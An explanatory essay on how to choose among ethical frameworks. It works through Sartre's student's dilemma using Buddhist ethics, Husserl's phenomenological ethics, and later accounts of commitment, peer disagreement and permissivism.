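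Charles Goodman interprets Buddhist ethics as consequentialist and relies heavily on Śāntideva. In the *Training Anthology*, Śāntideva writes that a bodhisattva fails if he neglects, even for a moment, to work to end all beings' suffering and bring about their happiness. That work includes causing a small pain to prevent a great one. The *Bodhicaryāvatāra* permits a compassionate person to do forbidden things that he sees will be beneficial. It also advises bodhisattvas to give up their lives for someone equally compassionate but not for someone less so, because an equal exchange involves no overall loss. Goodman counts both virtue and happiness as parts of welfare, which helps explain why Buddhist authors write so much about character.

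The sentence from the *Training Anthology* sounds much like utilitarianism, but it defines a breach of the bodhisattva's vow, so it may not state what is right for people who have never taken that vow. Harris (2015), in *On the Classification of Śāntideva’s Ethics in the Bodhicaryāvatāra*, doubts that the evidence supports any classification. Śāntideva believed that people who seek others' happiness become happy and that those who seek their own suffer. If he was right, a bodhisattva who aims at everyone's welfare and one who aims at his own perfection will act alike, so no example will show which aim is more basic.

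Jay Garfield regards both comparisons with Western theories as misleading. In *What is it like to be a bodhisattva?*, he reads Śāntideva as describing how moral life appears to an unawakened person and to an awakened one. He notes that the *Bodhicaryāvatāra* as a whole is about the aspiration to awaken for others' sake and how to cultivate it. The chapter on patience suits this reading well. Śāntideva teaches the reader to see an enemy's behaviour as the product of conditions the enemy did not choose, so that anger no longer seems to make sense.

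Charles Hallisey denies that Theravāda ethics has a general theory. His particularism fits the variety of the texts. The Buddha told Rāhula to consider consequences, excused the man with the contaminated food because of his intention, and held monks to rules that matter only because they vowed to keep them. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a particularist has little to say when such considerations conflict. Javier Hidalgo explains the variety differently, arguing that what people ought to do depends on how far along the path they are. Beginners still believe in a self and have reason to improve it, while advanced practitioners treat all suffering as equally bad.

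Keown and Goodman disagree less than they seem to, because Keown proposed his account mainly for the Theravāda and finds a kind of consequentialism in the Mahāyāna. Their disagreement is mostly about what makes an action right. The precepts, the meditations and Rāhula's test are procedures for deciding what to do, and someone can use them without knowing whether Keown or Goodman is right.

### The student's choice in Buddhist terms

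A Buddhist would probably advise Sartre's student to stay with his mother. Looking after her breaks no precept, whereas joining a fighting unit means preparing to kill. Buddhists rejected the Hindu teaching that soldiers who die in a just war go to heaven, and thought that those who die hating the enemy are likely to be reborn in hell or as animals. The Madhyamaka philosopher Candrakīrti considered giving one's life in battle no more admirable than giving up all one's possessions for gambling and drink. The student's wish to avenge his brother would be a further reason against fighting.

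Some Mahāyāna texts might allow the student to go and fight. One scripture permits a ruler to fight a defensive war with restraint and compassion, and Asaṅga's reasoning about the bandit could apply to an occupying army. But the student would have to want to save the German soldiers from the results of their own acts, as well as to save the French from the soldiers. That would be hard for a man whose brother they killed, and Asaṅga was writing about bodhisattvas. The office job the student dreaded would be easier to reconcile with the precepts than the fighting he hoped for.

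If the son followed Śāntideva's impartiality, he could not favour his mother just because she is his. Equal concern for everyone could still keep him at home, because he knows what she needs and can be sure of helping her. Better odds of reaching a unit would weaken this reason for staying, as they did in the consequentialist's calculation, but they would not make killing out of hatred any better.

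### Advice for people facing rival teachers

In the Kālāma Sutta, an early discourse numbered AN 3.65 in some editions, the people of the town of Kesaputta tell the Buddha that visiting teachers praise their own doctrines and disparage everyone else's, and that they cannot tell who is speaking the truth. The Buddha agrees that they have reason to doubt. He tells them not to rely on reports, legends, traditions, scripture, logical conjecture, inference, analogies, agreement with views they have pondered, probability, or the thought that someone is their teacher. They should abandon qualities that they know for themselves to be unskilful and blameworthy, that observant people criticise, and that lead to harm and suffering when put into practice. They should adopt qualities that they know to be skilful and blameless, that observant people praise, and that lead to welfare and happiness. He then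 asks them about greed, aversion and delusion, and they agree that all three are unskilful, blameworthy and harmful.

Soma Thera calls the *Kalama Sutta* the Buddha's "charter of free inquiry". Thanissaro Bhikkhu, in the note to his own translation, rejects the idea that it permits people to believe whatever seems right to them, as it is often cited to show. The discourse lists one's own reasoning, as well as other people's authority, among the unreliable grounds for belief. A belief has to produce good results in practice, and because people misjudge results, they must also check it against the judgement of the wise.

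These tests are demanding, and they work better for traits than for doctrines. People can observe what greed does to them, but not whether they will be reborn. To apply the tests, they also have to decide who is wise, and as Sartre complained, people choose an adviser whose advice they can predict.

In the Apaṇṇaka Sutta (MN 60), the Buddha discusses rebirth with householders who have found no teacher they trust. Some teachers say that good and bad deeds bear fruit in another life, others deny it, and the householders cannot find out for themselves who is right. He offers them what the translation *A Safe Bet* calls a "safe-bet teaching". People who accept karma and rebirth will tend to behave well and the wise will praise them in this life, while people who deny it will tend to behave badly and be criticized. Finnigan's *The Buddha’s Lucky Throw and Pascal’s Wager* sets out the options in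 a decision table, simplified below.

| | Karma and rebirth are real | They are not real |
|---|---|---|
| Accept them | Praise now, good rebirth | Praise now, no rebirth |
| Deny them | Criticism now, bad rebirth | Criticism now, no rebirth |

Accepting karma and rebirth gives the better result in both columns. Decision theorists say that such an option dominates the other, and a person can choose it without estimating probabilities. Even the worst result of accepting is better than the best result of denying. Finnigan thinks the Buddha's argument is probably the earliest surviving example of such reasoning, about two thousand years before Pascal argued that it is rational to bet on God. Pascal's best-known version of his argument multiplies an infinite reward by its probability, which the Buddha does not do.

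Finnigan concludes that the wager does not rationally require anyone to accept karma and rebirth. She questions a passage in the middle of the argument where the Buddha asserts that there is another world, which is the point in doubt. Some scholars suspect that a later editor inserted the passage. The table also assumes that belief and good conduct go together. A kind and honest person who denied rebirth would deserve praise now and, if karma depends on intentions and acts, might expect a fairly good rebirth too. The wager is therefore a stronger argument for behaving well than for believing in rebirth. It also covers only two possibilities. If a god might punish people for believing in karma, accepting karma would no longer be best in every column, and the householders would need to weigh probabilities.

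## Husserl's phenomenology as a guide

Edmund Husserl (1859–1938) took a doctorate in mathematics and turned to philosophy after hearing Franz Brentano lecture in Vienna. He founded phenomenology, the study of how things appear in experience. He also lectured on ethics for many years and tried to use phenomenology to work out what people ought to do. He gave two different answers, and he reached the second by thinking about bonds like the one between Sartre's student and his mother.

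### Intentionality, evidence and bracketing

Intentionality is the directedness of consciousness, meaning that an experience is nearly always an experience of something. When people hope or fear, there is something in particular that they hope for or fear. People can also be directed at the same thing in different ways, as when one person doubts that it is raining and another hopes that it is.

Husserl used the word "evidence" for cases in which the thing itself is present just as the person took it to be, whereas the word usually means something that supports a claim, such as a footprint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl* gives the example of someone who believes a passport is in the desk drawer, opens the drawer and sees it there. The belief has not changed, but the passport is now directly given. Evidence in this sense comes in degrees, because we see a desk from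 only one side at a time. It can also mislead us, though Husserl thought only further evidence could show that it had.

In everyday life, people take for granted that the world exists. Bracketing means setting this assumption aside in order to describe how things appear. Someone who brackets a desk notices that she sees only its front and expects it to have a back, but she doesn't start to doubt that the desk is there. Husserl called bracketing *epoché*, a Greek word that the Pyrrhonian sceptics had used differently, to mean withholding judgement when the arguments on each side seem equally strong.

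Husserl hoped that these ideas would let philosophy begin without a prior theory. Any theory rests on premises, and a critic can always ask for reasons to accept them. Husserl thought this demand for reasons ends when something is directly given. His rule was to accept whatever experience presents directly, but only within the limits in which it is presented. He believed we can also grasp some general truths this way. By imagining the desk altered in every possible respect, we can see that any solid object must appear from one side at a time, without examining other desks to confirm it. If there are similar truths about valuing and willing, ethics could rest on them without first assuming a theory such as utilitarianism or Kantianism.

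### Choosing a philosophy by temperament or period

In "Philosophy as Rigorous Science" (1911; translated by Quentin Lauer in *Phenomenology and the Crisis of Philosophy*, 1965), Husserl attacked the idea that a philosophy only expresses the character of its author or its age. People sometimes reach this conclusion when they despair of settling disputes between frameworks. He criticized both historicism, which treats ideas as valid only for the period that produced them, and "worldview philosophy", which tries to turn the experience and wisdom of an age into a system that people can live by. He quotes his contemporary Wilhelm Dilthey's claim that historical awareness destroys belief in a universally valid philosophy more thoroughly than the disagreements between philosophers do.

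Husserl replies that the history of an idea does not settle whether it is true. Mathematical ideas have changed too, but mathematicians do not ask historians whether a theorem is true. A consistent historicist would also have to say that the laws of logic, and historicism itself, are valid only for their time. Husserl adds that we can criticise past systems only if philosophical claims can be objectively right or wrong. If we can show that a philosopher used confused concepts, it must be possible to use clear ones.

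The comparison with mathematics is convincing, but the point about criticism proves less than Husserl wanted. We can show that an argument for an ethical theory fails even if there is no better argument to find. Husserl may also have been unfair to Dilthey, who rejected historical scepticism himself, as Husserl concedes in a footnote. Soffer notes in *The critique of historicism and Weltanschauung philosophy in "philosophy as rigorous science"* that Husserl had earlier defended logic against relativism and was now defending philosophy as a whole.

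Husserl objected to passing off a worldview as science, but he did not despise worldviews. He accepted that some people are theoretical by nature while others, such as artists and lawyers, have practical vocations, and he did not think philosophers could tell everyone which kind of philosophy to pursue. A worldview has to be ready within one lifetime, whereas a science grows over generations, and he thought that philosophers who wanted a system soon enough to live by it would leave their successors with the same confusion. But he also admitted that scientific philosophy had not begun and that "we cannot wait" to take a position on how to live. The student could not wait either. In 1911 Husserl could warn him against mistaking his outlook for knowledge but had no finished science to offer instead.

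### The early ethics

Husserl was already trying to build the ethical part of that science in lectures he gave at Göttingen between 1908 and 1914. According to *Husserl's personalist ethics* (Melle, 2007), he modelled it on logic. A valid form of argument is valid whatever the argument is about, and Husserl looked for laws of valuing and willing that are equally independent of subject matter. One such law is that anyone who wills an end ought also to will the means it requires. A person who wills the end but refuses the means is being unreasonable, though she does not contradict herself. Another law is that nobody can will to bring about something they are convinced already exists.

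Such laws only secure consistency. As Melle points out, a man who enjoys torturing animals is consistent when he tortures his dog. Husserl therefore needed a way to show that some things really are good or bad. He thought feelings could do this by presenting a thing's value somewhat as seeing presents its colour. He criticised Kant for separating reason from feeling, and Loidolt (2009), in *Husserl and the Fact of Practical Reason*, compares a will without feeling to a colour that takes up no space.

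Husserl took his laws for comparing goods largely from Brentano. Two goods together are better than either alone, and a good mixed with something bad is worse than the same good by itself, provided that neither part changes the value of the other. Under the law of absorption, the better option in any choice absorbs the merely good one, and the best absorbs all the rest. An absorbed option is still good in itself, but choosing it would be wrong. These laws lead to a categorical imperative very different from Kant's: "Do the best among the achievable!"

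Suppose a teacher has a free evening. She could visit a friend in hospital, go to a concert or write a reference for a former pupil. She judges the visit better than the concert and the concert better than the reference, and she does not have time for both the visit and the concert. The visit therefore absorbs the concert. She then realises she could write the reference on the train to the hospital. Doing both is better than the visit alone, so the combination absorbs the visit alone, and it would now be wrong for her to spend the journey looking out of the window. She could also write the reference during the concert interval, but that combination is worse than the visit with the reference, so she ought to visit her friend and write on the way.

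The example shows that the imperative never permits a second-best option. It also shows the limits of the laws, since the teacher had to see for herself that the visit was better than the concert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes Husserl's early ethics as consequentialist, and it resembles Railton's version in recognising many kinds of good and requiring people to bring about the best total.

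The student would first have to work out what he could realistically achieve. He could comfort his mother, but he could make only a small and uncertain contribution to freeing France. He would then ask which of his options was best. If the answer was to leave, his mother's comfort would be absorbed, just as the concert was. He might feel sorry for her, but he would have no unmet obligation to her.

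### Geiger's objection and the ethics of love

Moritz Geiger, one of the young philosophers who gathered around Husserl in Göttingen, objected that it would be absurd to require a mother to first consider whether helping her child was the best thing she could do. Husserl came to agree and often returned to the example in later manuscripts.

A defender of the early ethics could answer Geiger by separating the criterion of rightness from the decision procedure, as Railton does. On this view, the mother should help her child without calculating, and her act is right because it is the best available. But Husserl came to doubt the criterion as well. In a note to his lectures of 1919–20, which Melle quotes, he asks whether the best good I can achieve is really what I absolutely ought to do. He writes that he will have to give up his doctrine of the categorical imperative or at least put new limits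 on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the change partly to his work on what makes someone a person and partly to the First World War, in which his youngest son died in battle.

In Husserl's later ethics, love creates obligations of its own. He understood love as more than a strong feeling. A mother's love, for example, begins in instinct but becomes a conscious decision to care for her child. People can also love a field of value, such as science, art or politics, and experience it as a vocation. A person who loves in this way has an obligation that Husserl called an absolute ought, which binds her as an individual rather than everyone in the same situation. If she ignored it, she would feel that she had betrayed herself. Bernard Williams later argued, similarly, that utilitarianism cuts people off from their deepest commitments.

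Husserl held that an ordinary good counts for nothing against a value rooted in such love, unless the person has made that good part of what she loves. When two absolute obligations conflict, neither absorbs the other. The teacher has no remaining obligation to attend the concert she misses, but a mother who has to fail her child for the sake of something else she loves has sacrificed part of herself, and the loss continues to weigh on her. Cabrera distinguishes this kind of sacrifice in Husserl's manuscripts from one in which people give themselves up for someone else or their community.

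Melle thinks Husserl meant to limit the early ethics, not abolish it. Rational comparison still has a place among ordinary goods, so the teacher can go on planning her evenings as before.

Husserl's articles on renewal, published in the Japanese magazine *Kaizo* in 1923 and 1924, are more rationalist than his private notes from the same period. He argues that ethical life begins when someone looks at her life as a whole and decides to reform it. Loidolt explains that the motive is often disappointment, because a person who discovers that something she valued is worthless may start to question her other values. The imperative is now to lead a life that she can justify throughout by her own insight. Husserl treats choosing a career as only a preliminary to ethics in these articles, whereas in his private notes a vocation can be an absolute duty.

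Dodd (2009) argues in *Husserl and Kant on Persönlichkeit* that Husserl did not appreciate the force of Kant's idea of moral personality, which left him open to the charge of perfectionism, the view that ethics is fundamentally about perfecting oneself. The charge has some force against a theory in which a mother helps her child because she would otherwise betray herself. Husserl's best defence is that the mother is thinking about her child, and that self-betrayal describes what failing the child would be like. He also wrote that each person shares responsibility for how others live.

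### The student's choice in the later ethics

Husserl's usual example of a conflict between absolute values was love for one's child against love for one's country. The student's dilemma is almost exactly the same, with a mother in place of the child. Husserl thought that a parent might be absolutely obliged to put the country first, but that this would be a tragic sacrifice and not simply the better choice.

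The student would therefore have to ask what he himself was called to do. If his devotion to his mother was a love of this kind and his patriotism was not, he ought to stay, even if leaving would do more good. If he loved both in this way, comparing goods could not settle the choice, and he would be right to feel that he had wronged his mother by leaving or his country by staying. Under the further test in the renewal articles, he could ask whether he could still justify his choice when he looked back over his life. A decision made mainly out of fear or a wish for revenge would probably fail that test.

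This seems truer to his situation than the early ethics, under which his mother's grief would have no further claim on him once he had found the best option. But it gives him less help in choosing. Sartre had objected that the student could not tell how much he loved his mother until he had acted. Husserl can reply that love is partly a decision, so the student does not have to measure it as if it were already fixed. Yet if he has not decided, his love is not settled enough to guide him, and telling him to follow his calling does not help him choose.

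### Whether bracketing can be completed

In "Philosophy as Rigorous Science", Husserl asks philosophers to accept nothing given in advance, including tradition and the authority of great names. Lauer, in a note to his translation of Husserl, wonders whether this is humanly possible, or even desirable. People learn to describe experience in a language they did not invent, and words like "mother", "duty" and "country" already carry moral ideas. The French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty later concluded that nobody can carry out the procedure completely.

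Phenomenologists can reply that bracketing a belief means staying aware of it without relying on it, which does not require an empty mind. Anyone can do this with one belief at a time. The student could set aside the assumption that a good son never leaves his mother, and then consider what she seems to ask of him. Husserl later emphasised how much people inherit from their families and communities, and he thought that meeting other cultures helps them notice this inheritance.

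This reply makes bracketing a useful discipline but weakens the claim that philosophy can begin without presuppositions. If some assumptions always go unnoticed, a description that seems free of theory may still depend on them. Worley based a series of blog posts, *Phenomenological AI Alignment*, on Husserl's method, and later wrote that he still endorsed their spirit but not necessarily everything in them.

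### Whether people see the same values

Someone who doubts that the passport is in the drawer can go and look. If one person feels sure that the student's mother matters more and another feels sure that France does, it is much less clear what would settle the dispute. Husserl modelled valuing on perception, but he also held that feelings are "blind" and do not present objects by themselves, so the intellect has to light them up with a "logical torch". Loidolt sees a difficulty here and asks what exactly the torch lights up. She also argues that valuing always belongs to a particular person in a particular situation, which makes it unlikely that a detached observer could identify the correct ranking.

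Phenomenologists also sometimes disagree with one another. In *Do Scheler's Objections to Kant also affect Husserl's Ethics?*, Chu García reports that Husserl and Max Scheler, another leading phenomenologist, criticized Kant in similar ways and both gave individual identity a decisive role in ethics. But they differed over whether a phenomenological ethics should include imperatives.

Husserl could answer that disagreement is normal at the start of an inquiry. Perceptions also conflict, and people correct them by looking again and comparing what they see. He linked objective truth to what inquirers would agree on in the end. People can correct some value judgments in a similar way. For example, a man who admires ruthlessness may change his mind after seeing what it does to people. But nobody can show that such corrections would eventually lead everyone to rank values the same way, and the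 student has no time to find out.

The later ethics needs less agreement, because two people may have different callings without either being mistaken. Zamiri (2025), in *The Role of Emotion in Husserl's Phenomenological Approach to Ethics*, argues that giving emotion this role does not lead to relativism. That seems right, because if the student is called to stay, it is true that he ought to, whatever anyone else thinks. A worse problem is that people can be wrong about their callings. A fanatic may also feel that he would betray himself by holding back, and Husserl wrote that the force of an inner call does not depend on rational justification. The renewal articles would require the fanatic to justify his life by insight, but the manuscripts give love priority over such reasoning. Melle concludes that Husserl could resolve this tension between love and reason only through a rational faith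 in God.

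## Committing to one framework without a decisive reason

Someone who finds one framework more credible than the others has some reason to follow it. But a person may see no decisive reason for any framework and still have to decide how to live. Several philosophers have argued that everyone is ultimately in this position, because reasons rule out some options but don't settle which of the rest to choose, so the agent has to decide.

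### Sartre's argument from the student

Sartre considers where his student might look for an answer and argues that the student would still have to decide for himself. Christian teaching requires him to love his neighbour and take the harder road, but it doesn't settle which road is harder or whether he owes more to his mother or to the soldiers. Sartre thinks the student's feelings and advisers cannot decide for him either.

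Even if God sent someone a sign, that person would have to decide what it meant. While Sartre was a prisoner, he met a Jesuit who had lost his father as a child, gone to school on charity, been unhappy in love and, at twenty-two, failed his military examination. The man concluded that God meant him for a religious life. Sartre points out that he could equally have decided to become a carpenter or a revolutionary. Sartre, an atheist, thought that without God no values exist before we choose them. But he adds that God's existence would make no difference, since people would still have to decide for themselves what to do.

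Sartre denies that this makes choice a matter of whim. The student cannot avoid choosing, because if he does nothing he stays at home. Sartre compares him to a painter, who has no rule for what to paint but whose finished picture we can still judge. He also argues that people who blame their passions, or who claim that their values were forced on them, are deceiving themselves. He thinks anyone who sees that values depend on freedom must want everyone to be free.

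The last step is weak, since a tyrant could prize his own freedom and care nothing for other people's. Sartre also holds that a person who chooses for himself chooses for all mankind, which is hard to reconcile with his view that staying and leaving are equally defensible. The main argument shows that guidance needs interpretation, but some interpretations can still be better than others, as they are when doctors interpret symptoms.

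The philosopher Charles Taylor made a more damaging objection in "What Is Human Agency?" (1977). The student has a dilemma only because his mother and his country already have claims on him. If his choice created those claims, he could end the dilemma by cancelling one of them. Taylor's objection still allows the more modest conclusion that the student has real reasons on both sides, they do not settle the matter, and he must decide anyway.

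### Hare's decision of principle

Hare (1952), in *The Language of Morals*, came to a similar conclusion by asking what it would take to justify a decision completely. Suppose an employer sacks a clerk who is always late. To justify this, he can describe how it affects the clerk's family, the other clerks and the business. If someone asks why those effects matter, he can state a principle and describe what happens when people follow it. If the questions continue, he will end up describing a whole way of life.

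Suppose the description were complete and the questioner still asked, "But why should I live like that?" Hare thinks nothing would be left to say, because the description would already contain everything that could count as an answer. The questioner has to make what Hare calls a decision of principle. He must either accept this way of life or find another and try to live by that.

Hare denies that such a decision is arbitrary. He imagines a clairvoyant who has no principles but knows every effect of every option. If this man cannot say why he chose an option, we might call his choice arbitrary. If he says he was avoiding certain effects, he has begun to form a principle. A decision about a complete way of life would take account of everything relevant, so Hare considers it the most well-founded decision possible.

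That is too generous. The decision would be fully informed, but another person with the same information could make the opposite one. Hare says that calling the decision unfounded is like calling a complete description of the universe unfounded because no further fact could confirm it. But a description of the universe can be false, and Hare does not explain what would make a way of life mistaken.

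Hare's requirement that people try to live by their principles is more helpful. A learner driver is taught always to signal before stopping. When a child runs into the road, the driver keeps both hands on the wheel instead of signalling, and from then on accepts an exception for emergencies. Hare thinks people revise moral principles in much the same way, so most decisions of principle are adjustments to what their elders taught them. He came to think that reason settles more than he had first allowed, and in *Moral Thinking* (1981) he argued that fully rational moral thinking leads to a form of utilitarianism.

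### Philosophical positions as stances

In *Précis*, a summary of his book *The Empirical Stance*, the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen (2002) argues that many philosophical positions are stances rather than doctrines. A stance is a cluster of attitudes, commitments and values, and may include some beliefs.

Van Fraassen's main example is empiricism, and Kusch reconstructs his argument in *Stances, Voluntarism, Relativism*. Suppose that empiricism is the doctrine that experience is our only source of information. Empiricists also admire science, which gives every empirical hypothesis a fair test. Their own doctrine would then be one more hypothesis, and so would the views of the metaphysicians who deny it. Empiricists would have to test those views before dismissing them, but they want to dismiss them without a test. Van Fraassen concludes that what unites empiricists is admiration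 for empirical inquiry and dissatisfaction with explanations that merely postulate hidden entities.

Evidence and logic will not settle whether to adopt a position that is largely a matter of values. Van Fraassen borrows an argument from the American philosopher William James. We want to believe as many truths and as few falsehoods as possible, but a bold believer gains more truths and makes more errors than a cautious one. Logic and probability theory do not determine how much risk to take. Van Fraassen therefore regards whatever reason permits as rational, and he calls rationality "bridled irrationality". The bridle is the requirement to be consistent and to avoid reasoning in ways that defeat one's own goals.

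Van Fraassen was writing about knowledge, but it is easy to see ethical frameworks the same way. A consequentialist and a Kantian may agree on all the facts but differ in what they care about. However, requiring only consistency rules out too little, since even Melle's dog torturer is consistent.

Even the demand for consistency is open to dispute. Kusch cites the logician Graham Priest, who accepts that some contradictions may be true and weighs consistency against other merits of a theory, such as simplicity and explanatory power. If this is permissible, a stance can rank consistency low without being irrational. That leaves only the rule against self-sabotage, which Kusch considers vague but perhaps the best we can do.

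### Picking and choosing

A shopper who wants one tin of soup from a shelf of identical tins has a reason to take a tin but no reason to take any particular one. In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called taking one anyway "picking". They reserved "choosing" for cases in which the act "is determined by the differences in one's preferences" over the options (quoted in Sunstein, *Picking vs. Choosing*). Picking can be sensible, since a shopper who waited for a reason would go without soup. *The Concept of Picking* argues that picking needs a different kind of justification from choosing but is just as desirable in the right circumstances.

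Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser raised the possibility that people also pick in some of their most important decisions. If justification ends where Hare thought it did, we may pick a way of life in the same way we pick a tin of soup.

The student's case seems different from the shopper's. The shopper would take either tin at once if it came with a small discount, but the offer of a slightly better coat from the Free French would have brought the student no nearer a decision. He cares a great deal about both options and is not indifferent between them, but neither seems better overall.

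Ullmann-Margalit later used "opting" for decisions likely to change a person's beliefs and values so much that they become a different person. Adopting an ethical framework can be such a decision. Someone who becomes a Kantian will judge her conversion by Kantian standards and probably approve of it. Van Fraassen describes a similar pattern in scientific revolutions, which scientists can justify afterwards but could not have justified beforehand. So the convert's satisfaction is poor evidence that she chose well, because she might have been just as satisfied with the alternative.

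### Commitments that create reasons

Ruth Chang describes options like the student's as "on a par", meaning that neither is better, they are not equally good, and we can still compare them. She thinks an agent facing such options can do more than pick one arbitrarily.

Chang (2009), in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, asks why rational people differ so much. One person has most reason to work on Wall Street and another to teach or go scuba diving, and facts about their psychology and surroundings do not seem to explain the whole difference. She argues that reasons have two sources. Some are given to us, such as the reason to avoid a hot stove because a burn would hurt. We create others by an act of will when we commit ourselves to something.

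Chang develops the idea in *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will*, using romantic love as an example. A promise gives someone a reason to act because she was already subject to the rule that people should keep their promises. Chang argues that committing to a partner works differently, because the commitment itself creates the special reasons that follow. A woman may have met two equally lovable men, but once she commits to one of them, she has reasons to look after him that she does not have to look after the other.

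Chang limits this power to cases in which the given reasons do not settle the matter. Nobody can create a reason for cruelty by committing himself to it. But the student could commit himself to his mother and so give himself most reason to stay. In *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, Chang calls this an "Activist View" of rational agency and contrasts it with the common "Passivist View", on which agents only discover and respond to reasons.

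One worry is that someone who creates a reason by an act of will can cancel it the same way. If the student leaves for England and loses heart in a Spanish camp, he could commit himself to his mother instead and go home. A promise would bind him more firmly, since only the person he made it to could release him. Chang's supporters can say that someone who gives up at the first difficulty was never really committed. That may be a correct description of commitment, but it doesn't explain why the student should keep to his.

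Her account also works better for choosing how to live than for choosing which theory to believe. Committing to Kantian ethics might give a person a reason to live as a Kantian, but it cannot make Kant's theory true.

### The accident of where one studied

In 1961, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), he observes that philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford mostly accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while those who trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. An analytic truth, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", is true because of its meaning alone, while a synthetic truth also depends on how the world is. W. V. Quine, the distinction's most famous critic, taught at Harvard.

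Cohen accepted the distinction, but he realised that he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. This disturbed him because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound. He couldn't explain the difference by ignorance, since the Oxford students knew Quine's arguments. He thought the same worry applied to his deeper convictions, because he had grown up in a communist family in Montreal and was still an egalitarian.

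Hare had similarly written that the principles of a stable upbringing, good or bad, come to have the force of an objective moral law. Two people raised with opposite principles will each feel that they simply see what is right.

Husserl was right that the history of a belief does not settle whether it is true. But Cohen still has to explain why his grounds are better than those of an equally clever Harvard graduate who has read the same papers. If he cannot, it is unclear why he should trust his own side. Someone who commits to a framework may be in a worse position, because she may think she is deciding freely when she is only doing what her teachers prepared her to do.

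### Disagreement among equals

Philosophers call people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at assessing it. David Christensen describes five friends dividing a restaurant bill. One works out in her head that each share is $43, and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Before checking, the first friend should become much less confident of her answer. Christensen thinks philosophical disagreements often call for similar modesty.

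Adam Elga defends a precise version called the equal weight view. When I discover that a peer disagrees with me, I should be no more confident that I am right than I would have expected to be before we both considered the question. For two peers, that means 50% confidence. I cannot count the disagreement itself as evidence that my peer has made a mistake, because she could say the same of me.

Thomas Kelly objects that this makes the original evidence almost irrelevant. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. I reason well and arrive at 0.2, while my peer reasons badly and arrives at 0.8. If we both move to 0.5, my good reasoning has gained me nothing. Kelly thinks the peer's opinion counts as evidence, but so do the original arguments, and whoever judged them correctly may stay closer to her first view. But both people will believe they judged correctly. Kelly may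 be right about what the evidence supports, but his view does little to help them find out which of them made the mistake.

The equal weight view seems to require anyone sure of an ethical framework to become less confident, given how evenly philosophers divide between consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. Elga thinks this problem is smaller than it looks. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and about many related moral and factual questions. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of those questions too, so she does not regard Beth as a peer. This reply preserves Ann's confidence, but it has a serious problem, because the more thoroughly her opponents disagree with her, the more easily she can discount them. It would let both sides of any deep dispute stay as confident as before.

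A person may stay committed to a framework after losing confidence that it is true. The student can act on his decision without believing that it is the only correct one. Van Fraassen's empiricists can likewise keep their values while admitting that intelligent people have others. But someone who gives equal weight to her peers' opinions cannot easily remain certain that her own framework is true.

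### Whether evidence permits more than one view

Permissivists hold that the same evidence can make more than one view reasonable. This could happen when two people balance James's two goals, gaining truth and avoiding error, differently. The bolder one may accept a theory about which the more cautious one suspends judgement, and neither has reasoned badly. If so, a peer's disagreement need not show that anyone has made a mistake.

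Roger White argues against permissivism by imagining a pill that randomly gives whoever takes it one of two opposing beliefs. If the evidence really permits either belief, he asks, why not take the pill instead of thinking the question through? Yet nobody would consider this a good way to form an opinion.

Miriam Schoenfield replies that people form beliefs using standards for weighing evidence, and that they expect their own standards to lead them to the truth more reliably than the alternatives. Cohen can therefore admit that a Harvard graduate is reasonable and still not want a pill to determine his own belief. Schoenfield thinks that in permissive cases he also need not abandon a belief just because he would have held another if he had studied elsewhere.

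This is a good defence against the charge of irrationality, but it gives less assurance that Cohen's belief is true, because he may have acquired his standards at Oxford along with the belief. Permissivism also leaves open how many frameworks the evidence permits. It might be reasonable to adopt either Kant's framework or Aristotle's, but not one on which other people's suffering does not matter.

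### MacIntyre's charge of arbitrary will

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argues that a morality has no authority if it rests on a choice made without a decisive reason. He finds this kind of choice in Kierkegaard's *Either/Or* (1843), which presents two ways of life, one devoted to the satisfactions of the moment and the other to duty. On MacIntyre's reading, the first choice between them has to come before all reasons, because anyone who offers a reason for choosing duty already takes that kind of reason seriously.

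MacIntyre asks how a principle adopted for no reason could bind the person who adopted it. A man who fasts for his health or his religion has a reason to continue when he is hungry, but a man who took up fasting for no reason can stop just as arbitrarily. MacIntyre believes that modern moral philosophy has often left people in this position, with first principles that express only a preference of the will. His remedy is to return to traditions of shared inquiry.

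His charge succeeds against Sartre's more extreme claims, such as that we invent our values, but applies less well to someone who already recognises reasons on both sides. The student's devotion to his mother has authority because she needs him, and she needed him before he decided anything. Choosing her only settles which of two genuine claims he will meet.

Choosing a whole framework is harder to defend in this way, because what counts as a reason varies between frameworks. But few people choose without any prior moral convictions. A person deciding between Kantian ethics and consequentialism usually already thinks that honesty and suffering both matter, and she can ask which framework better accounts for that. MacIntyre's objection would be decisive only against someone who set aside all such convictions before choosing.

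### Why systematise if there are no moral facts?

An anti-realist, who thinks there are no moral facts to discover, might ask why we should adopt a framework at all instead of doing whatever seems right in each case. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who leans towards anti-realism, takes up this question in two linked essays from 2023.

One of his examples is a set of three claims: it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, it is permissible to buy such a suit when the money could have saved a distant child, and there is no morally significant difference between the two cases. Each claim seems plausible, but they cannot all be true. A realist will infer that at least one is false, whereas an anti-realist may be tempted to dismiss the inconsistency.

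Carlsmith considers two common answers to the shrug and finds both inadequate. The first is that some people just like consistency. But a taste for order seems weak compared with a child's life or the loss of something one loves. The answer also misdescribes consistency, which limits the policies a person can have whatever her tastes, since nobody can both buy the suit and not buy it.

The second answer is that people with incoherent preferences lose money. Suppose someone prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples. Starting with an apple, she will pay a little to swap it for a pear, a little more to swap the pear for an orange, and more again to get the apple back. Carlsmith replies that such traps seem rare in real life and that she could avoid many of them by making a plan and sticking to it. To make her preferences coherent, she would also have to give up one of them,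 and she may care about it more than the money.

Carlsmith argues that systematic thinking lets people take responsibility for how they live. He divides this into understanding which policies are possible, understanding one's actual policy, and choosing what to become. For example, a man who declares that all men are equal but owns slaves has misunderstood himself, and we can use philosophy to show this before making any claim about what he should do.

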